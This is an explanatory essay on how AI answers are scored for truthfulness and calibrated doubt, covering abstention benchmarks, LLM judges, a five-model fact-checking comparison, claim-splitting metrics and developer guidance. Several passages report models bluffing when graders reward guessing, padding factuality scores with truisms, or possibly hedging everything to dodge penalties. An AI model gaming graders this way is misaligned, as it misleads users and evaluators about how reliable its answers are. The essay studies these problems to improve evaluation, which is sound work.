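One more attempt adds 1 to the bottom of this fraction and, if the answer is right, 2 to the top, so guessing raises the expected score when the model's credence in its answer is above F ÷ 2. A model with a score of 0.6, for example, gains by guessing whenever its credence is above 0.3. Since F can't exceed 1, this threshold is never above 0.5, which is too low for a doctor or a lawyer. The score still ranks the cautious model A (0.82) above the guesser B (0.76), because B's guesses had only a 20 per cent chance of being right.

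AA-Omniscience, from the model-ranking company Artificial Analysis, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and gives no points for abstaining. This is the rule Kalai and colleagues propose with t fixed at 0.5, so A would score 70 and B 52. A score of zero can mean that a model abstained on everything or that it was right and wrong equally often, so readers also need to see the share of questions it attempted.

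AbstentionBench, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether a model declines to answer when it should. It combines 20 data sets of questions, some of which have no known answer, leave out a necessary detail, rest on a false assumption, ask for a subjective judgement or depend on information that may be out of date. Abstaining is better than bluffing in all these cases, but a more specific reply would often be better. A model can ask for the missing detail, correct the false assumption or give the date of its information. If the grader counts all such replies as abstentions, the score won't show whether the model recognised what was wrong with the question.

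Kirichenko and colleagues also found that extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at abstaining, by 24 per cent on average, even on mathematics and science. The result would fit Kalai and colleagues' argument if the training rewarded only correct final answers, but other parts of the training could also be responsible. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the figure may not hold for models from late 2026.

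### When a rater finds both answers reasonable

Many evaluations ask whether a reply is helpful, relevant or toxic, so they lack the usual answer key. Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model as the judge. To check the judge, they have several people rate a sample of replies, combine the ratings into one label per reply, and count how often the judge's rating matches the label.

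This check assumes that each reply has one correct rating. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when that assumption is false. For instance, people may reasonably disagree about whether a long reply is helpful, and whether a joke is toxic may depend on the culture of its audience.

Most evaluators use forced choice, where a rater picks exactly one option. Guerdan and colleagues compare this with a response set, where the rater ticks every option that seems reasonable. A rater who thinks a joke could fairly be called toxic or not toxic would tick both "yes" and "no". Adding a "maybe" option to a yes/no question would record the same information if raters were instructed to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

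Suppose a person and a judge decide whether each joke in a set is toxic, and both consider "yes" and "no" reasonable answers for every joke. When forced to choose one answer, the person says "no" 80 per cent of the time and the judge says "yes" 80 per cent of the time. If their choices are independent, they both say "yes" on 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 per cent of the jokes and both say "no" on 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 per cent. They therefore agree on only 32 per cent of the jokes, even though they hold the same view of every joke.

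A second judge might consider "no" the only reasonable answer and always give it. This judge agrees with the person's forced choices 80 per cent of the time, so an evaluator would prefer it to the first judge. If the evaluator compared response sets instead, the first judge would match the person on every joke and the second on none.

Having more people rate each joke would not solve the problem. If five people all behave like the first rater and the majority decides, the label is "no" for about 94 per cent of the jokes. The second judge's agreement with the label rises to 94 per cent, while the first judge's falls to 23 per cent. The label looks more reliable because it comes from five people, but all five thought "yes" was also reasonable.

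The choice of judge matters when developers act on its ratings. Guerdan and colleagues consider two uses: filtering, in which the judge decides which outputs users may see, and estimating how common a problem is. In the example, when forced to choose, the person rates 20 per cent of the jokes as toxic and the first judge rates 80 per cent as toxic. A company that switched from human ratings to this judge would think toxicity had quadrupled, even if its product hadn't changed.

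Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. The judge that looked best under the usual forced-choice check performed up to 31 per cent worse than the judge they selected using response sets. That was the largest gap, so the loss will often be smaller. There should be no loss on a task where every item has one clearly correct rating, since a careful rater would then tick only one option.

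The forced-choice data can't show whether a task is of this kind. If half the raters say "yes" to an item and half say "no", at least three situations could have produced that result.

| What the raters think | Forced choice | Response sets |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone finds both answers reasonable | Half "yes", half "no" | All tick both |
| Half accept only "yes", half accept only "no" | Half "yes", half "no" | Half tick "yes", half tick "no" |
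| Everyone would accept only "yes" after careful reading, but half misread the item | Half "yes", half "no" | Half tick "yes", half tick "no" |

Response sets separate the first situation from the other two. To tell the second from the third, an evaluator could ask the same people to rate the item again more carefully. Those who disagree on principle should repeat their answers, and those who misread the item should correct theirs. Guerdan and colleagues include this distinction in their model by separating the options a rater would consistently accept from the ones the rater ticks on a given occasion.

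Response sets also have problems. A lazy rater can tick every option, and so can a judge that hasn't learned to tell clear cases from doubtful ones. The evaluator needs to include some clear cases to catch this. "Reasonable" is vague, so raters may differ over how strange a reading has to be before they leave it out. And because existing data sets generally contain only forced choices, a researcher reusing them has to estimate which other options people would have ticked, based on assumptions about how raters choose between two acceptable answers.

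### Five models on a thousand claims

Models also disagree with one another when they have to choose a single verdict, and it is hard to tell how much of this comes from the choices on offer. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Jordanov (2026) gave five models 1,000 recent claims that people had submitted to Lenz, a fact-checking platform, which had rewritten each claim as a neutral sentence with a date. The data are from 21 May. The models had to answer "True", "Mostly True", "Misleading" or "False" without explanation, and they were not given definitions of these labels.

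OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro worked from their training alone. A second version of Gemini 3 Pro and Perplexity's Sonar Pro could search the web. At least one model differed from the rest on 67 per cent of the claims. On 21 per cent, one model answered "True" and another "False".

The 67 per cent is less serious than it sounds, because it includes every claim on which even one of the five models disagreed with the others. If each model independently picked the most popular label 80 per cent of the time, all five would pick it on only 0.8⁵ = 33 per cent of claims, which is also the share on which the real models agreed. The 21 per cent is more worrying, because "True" and "False" can't both be right about the same clearly worded claim.

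Jordanov argues that exactly one of the four labels is correct for each claim, so at least one model must have been wrong whenever they disagreed. If so, the disagreements would give a minimum error rate even if nobody knew the right answers. But the labels overlap, because a true statement can mislead and a mostly true one is usually false in some detail. For the claim that incomplete forms are among the most common reasons for refusing an Egyptian visa, the models split between "True" and "Mostly True", and a rater using response sets might well tick both.

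The models also used the middle labels very differently. Claude Opus 4.7 chose "Mostly True" or "Misleading" for 45 per cent of the claims, while Gemini 3 Pro without search did so for 6 per cent. Two models with the same opinion of a claim could therefore give it different labels. All five models agreed on 328 claims, and they labelled 324 of those "True" or "False".

Jordanov did not compare the verdicts with correct answers, so the study can't show which model was most accurate. He also runs Lenz, which has an interest in showing that people shouldn't rely on a single chatbot. He left Lenz's own verdicts out of the analysis and published the data for each claim, so others can check the counts.

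### The missing "abstain" option

None of the labels let a model decline to answer. In an online discussion of the study, its author, posting as kostaj in *Disagreement among frontier LLMs on real-world fact-checks*, wrote that he had first tried an "Abstain" option but dropped it because some models used it heavily and he felt they were avoiding hard questions. Jordanov reports in the published study that some models routinely declined to judge the harder claims in preliminary runs while others always gave a verdict, and that an abstain option would have made the models difficult to compare.

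Leaving out the option to abstain is defensible if the aim is to compare verdicts, but for some claims abstention was the right answer. One critic in the discussion pointed to the claim that Ukraine had attacked Moscow with drones on 18 May 2026. A model without web search that had finished training before that date could not have checked this. The models split between "True" and "False", but some of that disagreement may be between guesses. An evaluator who wanted to know whether the models were avoiding hard questions could have kept the option and had people label the claims. Abstaining on a claim that the model usually gets right would count as avoidance, unlike abstaining on the drone attack.

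A new version of the study from August, by Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026), still has no abstain option. They now also argue that an abstention is useless to someone who wants a claim checked. This seems wrong, because a user who hears "I can't confirm this" knows to look elsewhere, but one who gets a guess may stop looking. They argue more convincingly that a model can express doubt without withholding a verdict, since they now ask each one to rate its confidence from 1 to 10.

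Much of the rest of the design also changed. The claims and most of the models were new. All the models could search the web, and they had to write two to four sentences of reasoning before each verdict. They chose from five labels with short definitions: "True", "Mostly True", "Mixed", "Mostly False" and "False". Claude Fable 5 gave no usable answer on about one claim in seven, so an older Claude model replaced it on those claims.

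All five models gave a usable verdict on 997 of the 1,000 claims. They disagreed on 63 per cent, and on 23 per cent at least two models were two or more steps apart on the scale. On 3 per cent, one model answered "True" and another "False". This is far below the 21 per cent in May, but *Beyond Benchmarks* warns against comparing the two sets of figures because the scale changed. The claims and models were also new, and web search was added, so the drop cannot be attributed to any one change.

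Four of the claims with the widest disagreement show how little the verdicts alone explain.

| Claim | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Sonar Deep Research | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery is illegal in every country | Mostly True | False | True | False | Mostly True |
| Chickens existed before chicken eggs | Mixed | Mixed | False | Mostly False | True |
| "Dihydrogen dioxide" is a wrong or nonstandard name for hydrogen peroxide | Mostly False | False | True | Mostly False | False |
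| The US Senate has approved a resolution halting hostilities against Iran | True | Mostly False | True | Mostly False | False |

The claim about slavery depends partly on what "illegal" means, since a country may refuse to recognise ownership of people without punishing it by law. The claim about chickens depends on whether a "chicken egg" is one that a chicken lays or one that a chicken hatches from. Chemists' naming rules should settle the third claim. The Senate's records should settle the fourth, once someone has checked the date and what the resolution does. More searching might lead the models to agree on the last two claims, but the first two need clearer wording.

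### Confidence next to the verdict

Models gave a 9 or 10 to 76 per cent of their answers in the August version, which made the confidence ratings less informative. They also used the scale differently. Gemini averaged 9.5 and Claude 8.2, so an 8 from Gemini probably expresses more doubt than an 8 from Claude. The models agreed more on their verdicts than on their confidence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 for verdicts and 0.44 for confidence (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

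The lowest of the five ratings was a better guide to disagreement. The models' verdicts were two or more steps apart on only 3 per cent of claims when every model rated its verdict 9 or 10, but on 54 per cent when at least one gave a rating of 6 or below. If an editor sent human checkers every claim with at least one rating below 9, they would check 546 of the 997 claims and catch about 94 per cent of these wide disagreements. If the editor sent only claims with at least one rating of 6 or below, they would check 149 claims but catch only about 35 per cent.

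These figures measure agreement, and five confident models can share a mistake, so measuring accuracy requires reference verdicts. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek against PolitiFact's verdicts on more than 6,000 claims. The standard models did poorly, and versions with step-by-step reasoning were hardly better. Web search helped only moderately, although PolitiFact's articles on the claims were available online.

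A model that disagrees with PolitiFact hasn't always made a factual error, because PolitiFact's middle ratings cover several different problems. But a model that can search the web and still misses a published verdict has often failed to find or use the evidence. A label such as "I don't know" would help readers in those cases only if the model detected that its search had failed.

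## How can an answer that mixes the four kinds of claim be judged?

A chatbot's answer can contain one sentence that deserves full trust and another that deserves none, so a single verdict on the whole answer fits neither. Suppose someone asks a chatbot on 1 October 2026 about Brelvik, a private company invented for this illustration, and gets this reply:

> Brelvik has existed since 2016. It makes robots that carry goods around warehouses. Its revenue was €300 million in 2025 and will reach €500 million in 2027. The company is worth €4 billion. It dominates its market.

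These five sentences make six claims, because the third contains both a result and a forecast. Two are routine, since Brelvik's catalogue confirms what the company makes and its audited accounts confirm its 2025 revenue.

The other four take more work. Suppose the evaluator finds a 2016 entry for Brelvik in the official company register. Investors bought shares at a valuation of €4 billion in June 2025, but employees sold some in August 2026 at a price that valued the company at €3.1 billion. Brelvik sells 38 per cent of the warehouse robots bought in Europe, more than any competitor, but only 6 per cent of all warehouse equipment. The table applies the four questions to each claim and adds a test.

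| | "Has existed since 2016" | "Will reach €500 million in 2027" | "Is worth €4 billion" | "Dominates its market" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How strong is the evidence? | Strong | Moderate | Strong for June 2025, but against the claim for August 2026 | Strong for the market shares |
| Has the event happened? | Yes | No | Yes, both share sales took place | Yes |
| What makes the claim so? | A register entry that the law treats as creating the company | What customers buy in 2027 | A price that buyers and sellers accept | Sales, and what "dominates" and "market" mean |
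| Is there an answer at all? | Yes | Yes, by early 2028 | Yes, for a named price and date | Not without a criterion |
| Labels | Verified, socially agreed | Probable | Socially agreed, verified for June 2025 | Indeterminate, on verified facts |
| Test | Check the source | Score the forecast | Name the price and the date | State the criterion |
| Result | Correct | Overconfident | Out of date | Depends on the criterion |

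The evaluator can criticise the forecast before 2028. Revenue would have to grow by 29 per cent a year to reach €500 million. If it grew by 30 per cent in 2025, reaching that target is possible but far from certain, and good forecasters might give it a 60 per cent chance. Saying that revenue "will reach" the target amounts to a credence of 1, which by their estimate has an expected Brier penalty of 0.40. Stating 60 per cent would reduce the expected penalty to 0.24.

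The evaluator can test "dominates" against several criteria. Brelvik is the largest seller of warehouse robots in Europe, so it dominates if being the largest is enough. Competition lawyers use a stricter standard. Under the European Commission's 2009 guidance, a firm is unlikely to be dominant if its market share is below 40 per cent, and Brelvik's is just under that. If the market includes all warehouse equipment, its share is far below 40 per cent.

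If each claim were marked simply true or false, graders with the same facts could give the answer different scores. A strict grader who marks everything unconfirmed as false gives it 3 out of 6, or 50 per cent. A second grader leaves out the forecast and the claim about dominance, marks the valuation false and gives it 3 out of 4, or 75 per cent. A generous grader leaves out only the forecast, reads "worth" as the price in June 2025 and "dominates" as "sells the most", and gives it 100 per cent.

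### Splitting an answer into claims

Researchers have automated the first step. In FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023, a language model breaks a biography into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information. A program then checks whether Wikipedia supports each claim, and the score is the share of supported claims. ChatGPT scored 58 per cent at the time.

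A chatbot can raise such a score by adding truisms. If the reply about Brelvik included six more claims such as "Brelvik is a company" and "Brelvik has customers", the strict grader's score would rise from 3 out of 6 to 9 out of 12, or 75 per cent. A 2024 filter called Core removes repeated and uninformative claims before scoring.

Splitting can also strip a claim of its context. A checker can't verify "It dominates its market" without knowing what "it" refers to. In 2024, Anisha Gunjal and Greg Durrett proposed using "molecular facts", which are claims that keep just enough context to stand alone.

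Other successors to FActScore select which claims to check. VeriScore (2024) extracts only claims that can be verified, and Claimify (2025), from researchers at Microsoft, leaves out ambiguous sentences if the context doesn't show which meaning the writer intended. This keeps unverifiable and ambiguous claims from distorting the score, but such a tool may skip the claim about dominance and the forecast. A reader who sees a high score should also ask how many sentences the tool left out.

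### Measuring a model's doubt about each claim

A model's uncertainty can show which claims need checking first. One way to estimate it is to ask the model the same question ten times and count how many replies support each claim. If nine replies give 2016 as Brelvik's first year and four forecast revenue of €500 million, the forecast has the higher estimated uncertainty.

*Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) refines this count. The researchers pool the claims from several replies and draw a network with a line from each reply to every claim it supports. The simple measure is the number of lines that reach a claim. They prefer to measure the average number of steps from a claim to the rest of the network, with fewer steps being better, because this also reflects how well the claim's supporting replies connect with the others.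 They then drop the doubtful claims and have the model write up the rest. With the threshold set so that 95 per cent of the remaining claims were true, their method kept 70 per cent more true claims than earlier methods.

Repetition only shows how consistently a model makes a claim. A model whose training data ended in 2025 might value Brelvik at €4 billion in all ten replies because that was the figure in the news. It might also repeat "dominates" ten times without applying any criterion for dominance.

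### Making a claim vaguer until it is reliable

A person who isn't sure whether a company started in 2016 or 2017 can say "around 2016". *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) presents a procedure for making claims less precise in this way, with a statistical guarantee.

1. They ask a model the same question 100 times and group the answers that mean the same thing.
2. They start with the most common answer and add others in order of similarity. If the most common date for Brexit is 2020, they add 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often, because neighbouring answers are easier to describe together.
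3. Another model writes a claim that fits every answer in the set and, ideally, none outside it.
4. On questions with known answers, they find how many of the 100 answers a claim has to cover for the error rate to stay below a chosen limit. They then use that cut-off for new questions.

Suppose 58 of 100 replies date Brelvik to 2016, 20 to 2017 and 12 to 2015, and the other 10 give various other answers. "Since 2016" covers 58 replies, "since 2016 or 2017" covers 78, and "since some time between 2015 and 2017" covers 90. If the fourth step gave a cut-off of 85, the model would use the 2015 to 2017 version. "I don't know" is the extreme case because it is compatible with every answer.

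The fourth step is a form of conformal prediction, the method also used to decide when a truth probe should abstain. It includes a statistical test to allow for luck in the choice of calibration questions. As with the probe, the guarantee holds only on average, for questions similar to the calibration questions.

Jiang and colleagues tested the procedure with Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They used half the questions in each data set for calibration and half for testing. One set, SimpleQA, contains short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4. When asked where the singer Pepi Litman was born, the model wrongly answered "Kiev". The vaguer answer of a major cultural centre in central or eastern Ukraine was still wrong, but a major cultural centre of Ukraine was right. Accuracy on SimpleQA rose as the claims became vaguer and stayed within the guaranteed range. It also rose on Natural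 Questions, a set of real Google searches.

When its answers were made vaguer, the small model scored higher than GPT-4o, which gets 38.2 per cent of SimpleQA right. The comparison favours the small model, because GPT-4o's score is for specific answers. GPT-4o also wrote the vaguer claims, although it was instructed not to correct mistakes. The error limits on SimpleQA ranged from 95 per cent down to 55, so even the strictest guaranteed only that at least 45 per cent of the answers would be right.

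Vaguer claims are also less useful. The grader in these tests accepted any true generalisation, so "living thing" counted as correct when the answer was "lion", and "somebody wrote it" was an acceptable answer to who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. Jiang and colleagues found that the claims contained steadily less information as accuracy rose. They think the user should control this trade-off. Unlike a model that abstains when unsure, theirs gives every user at least some information.

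The rewriting is imperfect. One of the three researchers checked 53 rewrites by hand and found that the vaguer claims covered 91 per cent of the answers they were meant to cover, but about a fifth of the answers they covered should have been left out.

Generating 100 replies to every question takes a lot of compute, so Jiang and colleagues also trained Llama to rewrite claims directly. The trained model did not change the founding date of the United States at any level of confidence, but it replaced "Carl Rackemann played 10 One-Day Internationals" with the claim that the number of matches was a positive integer.

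The trained model also turned "Tadashi Imai died in 1999" into "sometime between the 1960s and 2000", and then into a claim that the date is uncertain or not specifically known. The second version is true, since the Japanese film director died in 1991. The third makes a different kind of claim, about what people know, and it is false because his date of death is on record. A model makes a new error when it presents a gap in its own knowledge as something nobody knows.

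Vaguer wording would help with Brelvik's founding year and its forecast, which could become "between €400 million and €550 million". It would do little for the valuation, because "worth €3 billion to €5 billion" covers both share sales but leaves out the fall in price between them, so the valuation needs a date. "Dominates" is already too vague and needs a more exact word.

A model can instead keep its claim and add a hedge, which is what *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trains models to do. *Linguistic Calibration of Longform Generations* extends the idea to long answers with many claims. For example, a model might give a doctor a 60 per cent chance of diagnosis A and mention B and C as possibilities, which is more useful for choosing a treatment than a vague but safe "some kind of infection".

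### What developers and governments ask for

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans and colleagues asked what rules such answers should follow. They distinguished an honest system, which says only what it believes, from a truthful one, which says only what is true. They preferred truthfulness as a standard because outsiders can check it without knowing what a model believes, and because a developer can't meet it by training a model to believe convenient falsehoods.

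Since no system can avoid every error, Evans and colleagues proposed a ban on negligent falsehoods, statements that AI systems of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. A chatbot that could search the web and still valued Brelvik at €4 billion in October 2026 might violate this ban. Evans and colleagues also proposed that one body certify systems before release and another rule on disputed statements afterwards, but warned that political interests might capture these bodies and use them for censorship or propaganda.

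Since then, AI companies have written much of the detailed guidance themselves. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, the first version, from 2024, listed "Express uncertainty" among the default behaviours. It also ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The Brier score gives the same order if a confident answer has a credence of 1, a hedged answer has 0.7 and no answer counts as 0.5.

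OpenAI later ranked its rules. In the February 2025 version, "Do not lie" applied unless the user overrode it, while "Express uncertainty" was only a guideline, which the context of a conversation could override. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists another guideline, that models should state their assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. This guideline suits the claim "dominates its market" better.

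In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section, "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). On 29 October it reorganised the Model Spec around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency, and removed most detailed style guidance, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

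In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated, which means admitting uncertainty or ignorance when relevant and showing neither more nor less confidence than it has. Claude should also generally avoid being deliberately vague, although it may openly decline to answer. It should be even-handed on controversial subjects, but where the evidence is clear it should say so plainly.

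President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set two "unbiased AI principles" for language models that US federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

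The order's rule on uncertainty would cover the forecast about Brelvik, because information is incomplete, but not the word "dominates", because the evaluator has all the sales figures. Someone would still have to decide which information is reliable and which judgements are partisan. Evans and colleagues' warning about capture applies when the government is both the customer and the judge, whichever party is in office.

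These documents describe what their writers want from models. To find out how models behave, researchers have to test them.

### Can a model hide behind hedges?

So far, the evidence suggests that models hedge too little, though they might learn to add "possibly" to everything if evaluators punish confident errors. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 142 factual questions and found no hedge in 75 per cent of the wrong answers. Hedged answers were wrong 64 per cent of the time and unhedged ones 40 per cent, so the hedges carried a little information about correctness. Someone trying to tell wrong answers from right ones by the wording alone would succeed about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

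The models also failed to hedge more when a question lacked a crucial detail. Sadi and colleagues asked each question a second time with such a detail removed, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. When they answered, 52 per cent of their answers were wrong, compared with 39 per cent for the complete questions. Only 6 per cent of the answers mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption about it. Models like these would probably tell a user that Brelvik "dominates its market" without naming the market. The models in the study were instructed to answer concisely, which may have discouraged caveats.

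Models could still start to hide behind hedges if evaluators rewarded vagueness, as a grader that accepts "living thing" for "lion" does. A suitable scoring rule removes the incentive. For a range of years that should contain the right year with 90 per cent probability, one proper rule is

penalty = width of the range + 20 × distance by which the right year falls outside it.

If Brelvik dates from 2016, the answer "2015 to 2017" gets a penalty of 2, "1990 to 2026" gets 36, and "2016" gets none. If the right year is 2018, "2016" gets a penalty of 40 and "2015 to 2017" gets 22. A model therefore does best by giving a range as wide as its real doubt. For yes/no forecasts, the Brier score likewise rewards a model for stating its real level of doubt.

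Neither rule works for a sentence such as "some would say Brelvik dominates its market", which is almost impossible to refute. An evaluator cannot give it credit until the answer specifies a market and a criterion for dominance.

### Labelling is a judgement too

People who label claims don't always agree on what a hedge is. In *Wrong with Confidence*, two researchers sorted answers as hedged, qualified or assertive, and their first agreement score (kappa) was only 0.50. They reread their definitions, sorted the answers again and agreed on every one.

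Two researchers can agree perfectly and both be wrong. A later audit found 247 mislabelled replies that only asked for clarification or declined to answer. Most were labelled "incorrect". The two researchers had both labelled 19 of these replies, and both had marked all 19 "incorrect".

Ordinary readers differ as well. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) includes examples in which five people rated the confidence of a sentence from 0 to 100. For "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021", the ratings ranged from 45 to 65. For a statement with no hedge, they ranged from 70 to 85.

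Graded labels do have this limit, but so do true/false marks. The three graders who gave the Brelvik answer 50, 75 and 100 per cent also made judgements, but their scores don't show them. If they had recorded their answers to the four questions, they would have seen that they agreed about the share sales and the 38 per cent, and disagreed only about what "worth" and "dominates" should mean. They could then have argued about those two words, or reported a score for each reading.

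### False doubt about settled matters

A scale with many grades between true and false may lead people to see doubt where there is none. Journalists have made this mistake even without such a scale. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff sampled articles on global warming published in four leading US newspapers between 1988 and 2002. They reported in 2004 that 53 per cent of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that it is entirely natural, although most climate scientists had already accepted the human contribution.

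Giving the correct numbers may not undo the false impression of balance created by quoting one expert on each side. In experiments that Derek Koehler published in 2016, everyone saw how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue, and some people also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments perceived less agreement among the experts and distinguished less clearly between issues with and without a strong consensus.

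A model should label a claim based on the evidence, not on whether somebody objects. A website's claim that Riga is in Estonia is no reason to call the city's location "disputed". When the evidence is overwhelming, the model can leave out the label, as the IPCC's guidance lets scientists do. Labelling is harder when people disagree about whether a matter is settled. In those cases, the model can state the evidence and its source so that the reader doesn't have to rely on the label.

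### When users want a plain answer

Many people who ask a chatbot a question want an answer rather than a long discussion of uncertainty, and models seem to have learned this preference. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which models put helpfulness and decisiveness ahead of expressing doubt. It also cites a study in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when a situation was severe or the user sounded anxious, although a wrong answer may do the most harm in those cases.

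A hedge can help users even if they would rather not read it. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine began answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

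A plain answer can still be accurate about its own uncertainty. Here is the reply about Brelvik with each claim repaired:

> Brelvik has existed since 2016 and makes warehouse robots. Its revenue was €300 million in 2025 and has about a 60 per cent chance of reaching €500 million in 2027. Investors valued it at €4 billion in June 2025, but a share sale in August 2026 implied €3.1 billion. It sells 38 per cent of Europe's warehouse robots, more than any competitor.

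This version has 62 words, up from 37 in the original. Almost all of the extra words are dates, prices and market figures that a potential investor would otherwise have had to ask for.
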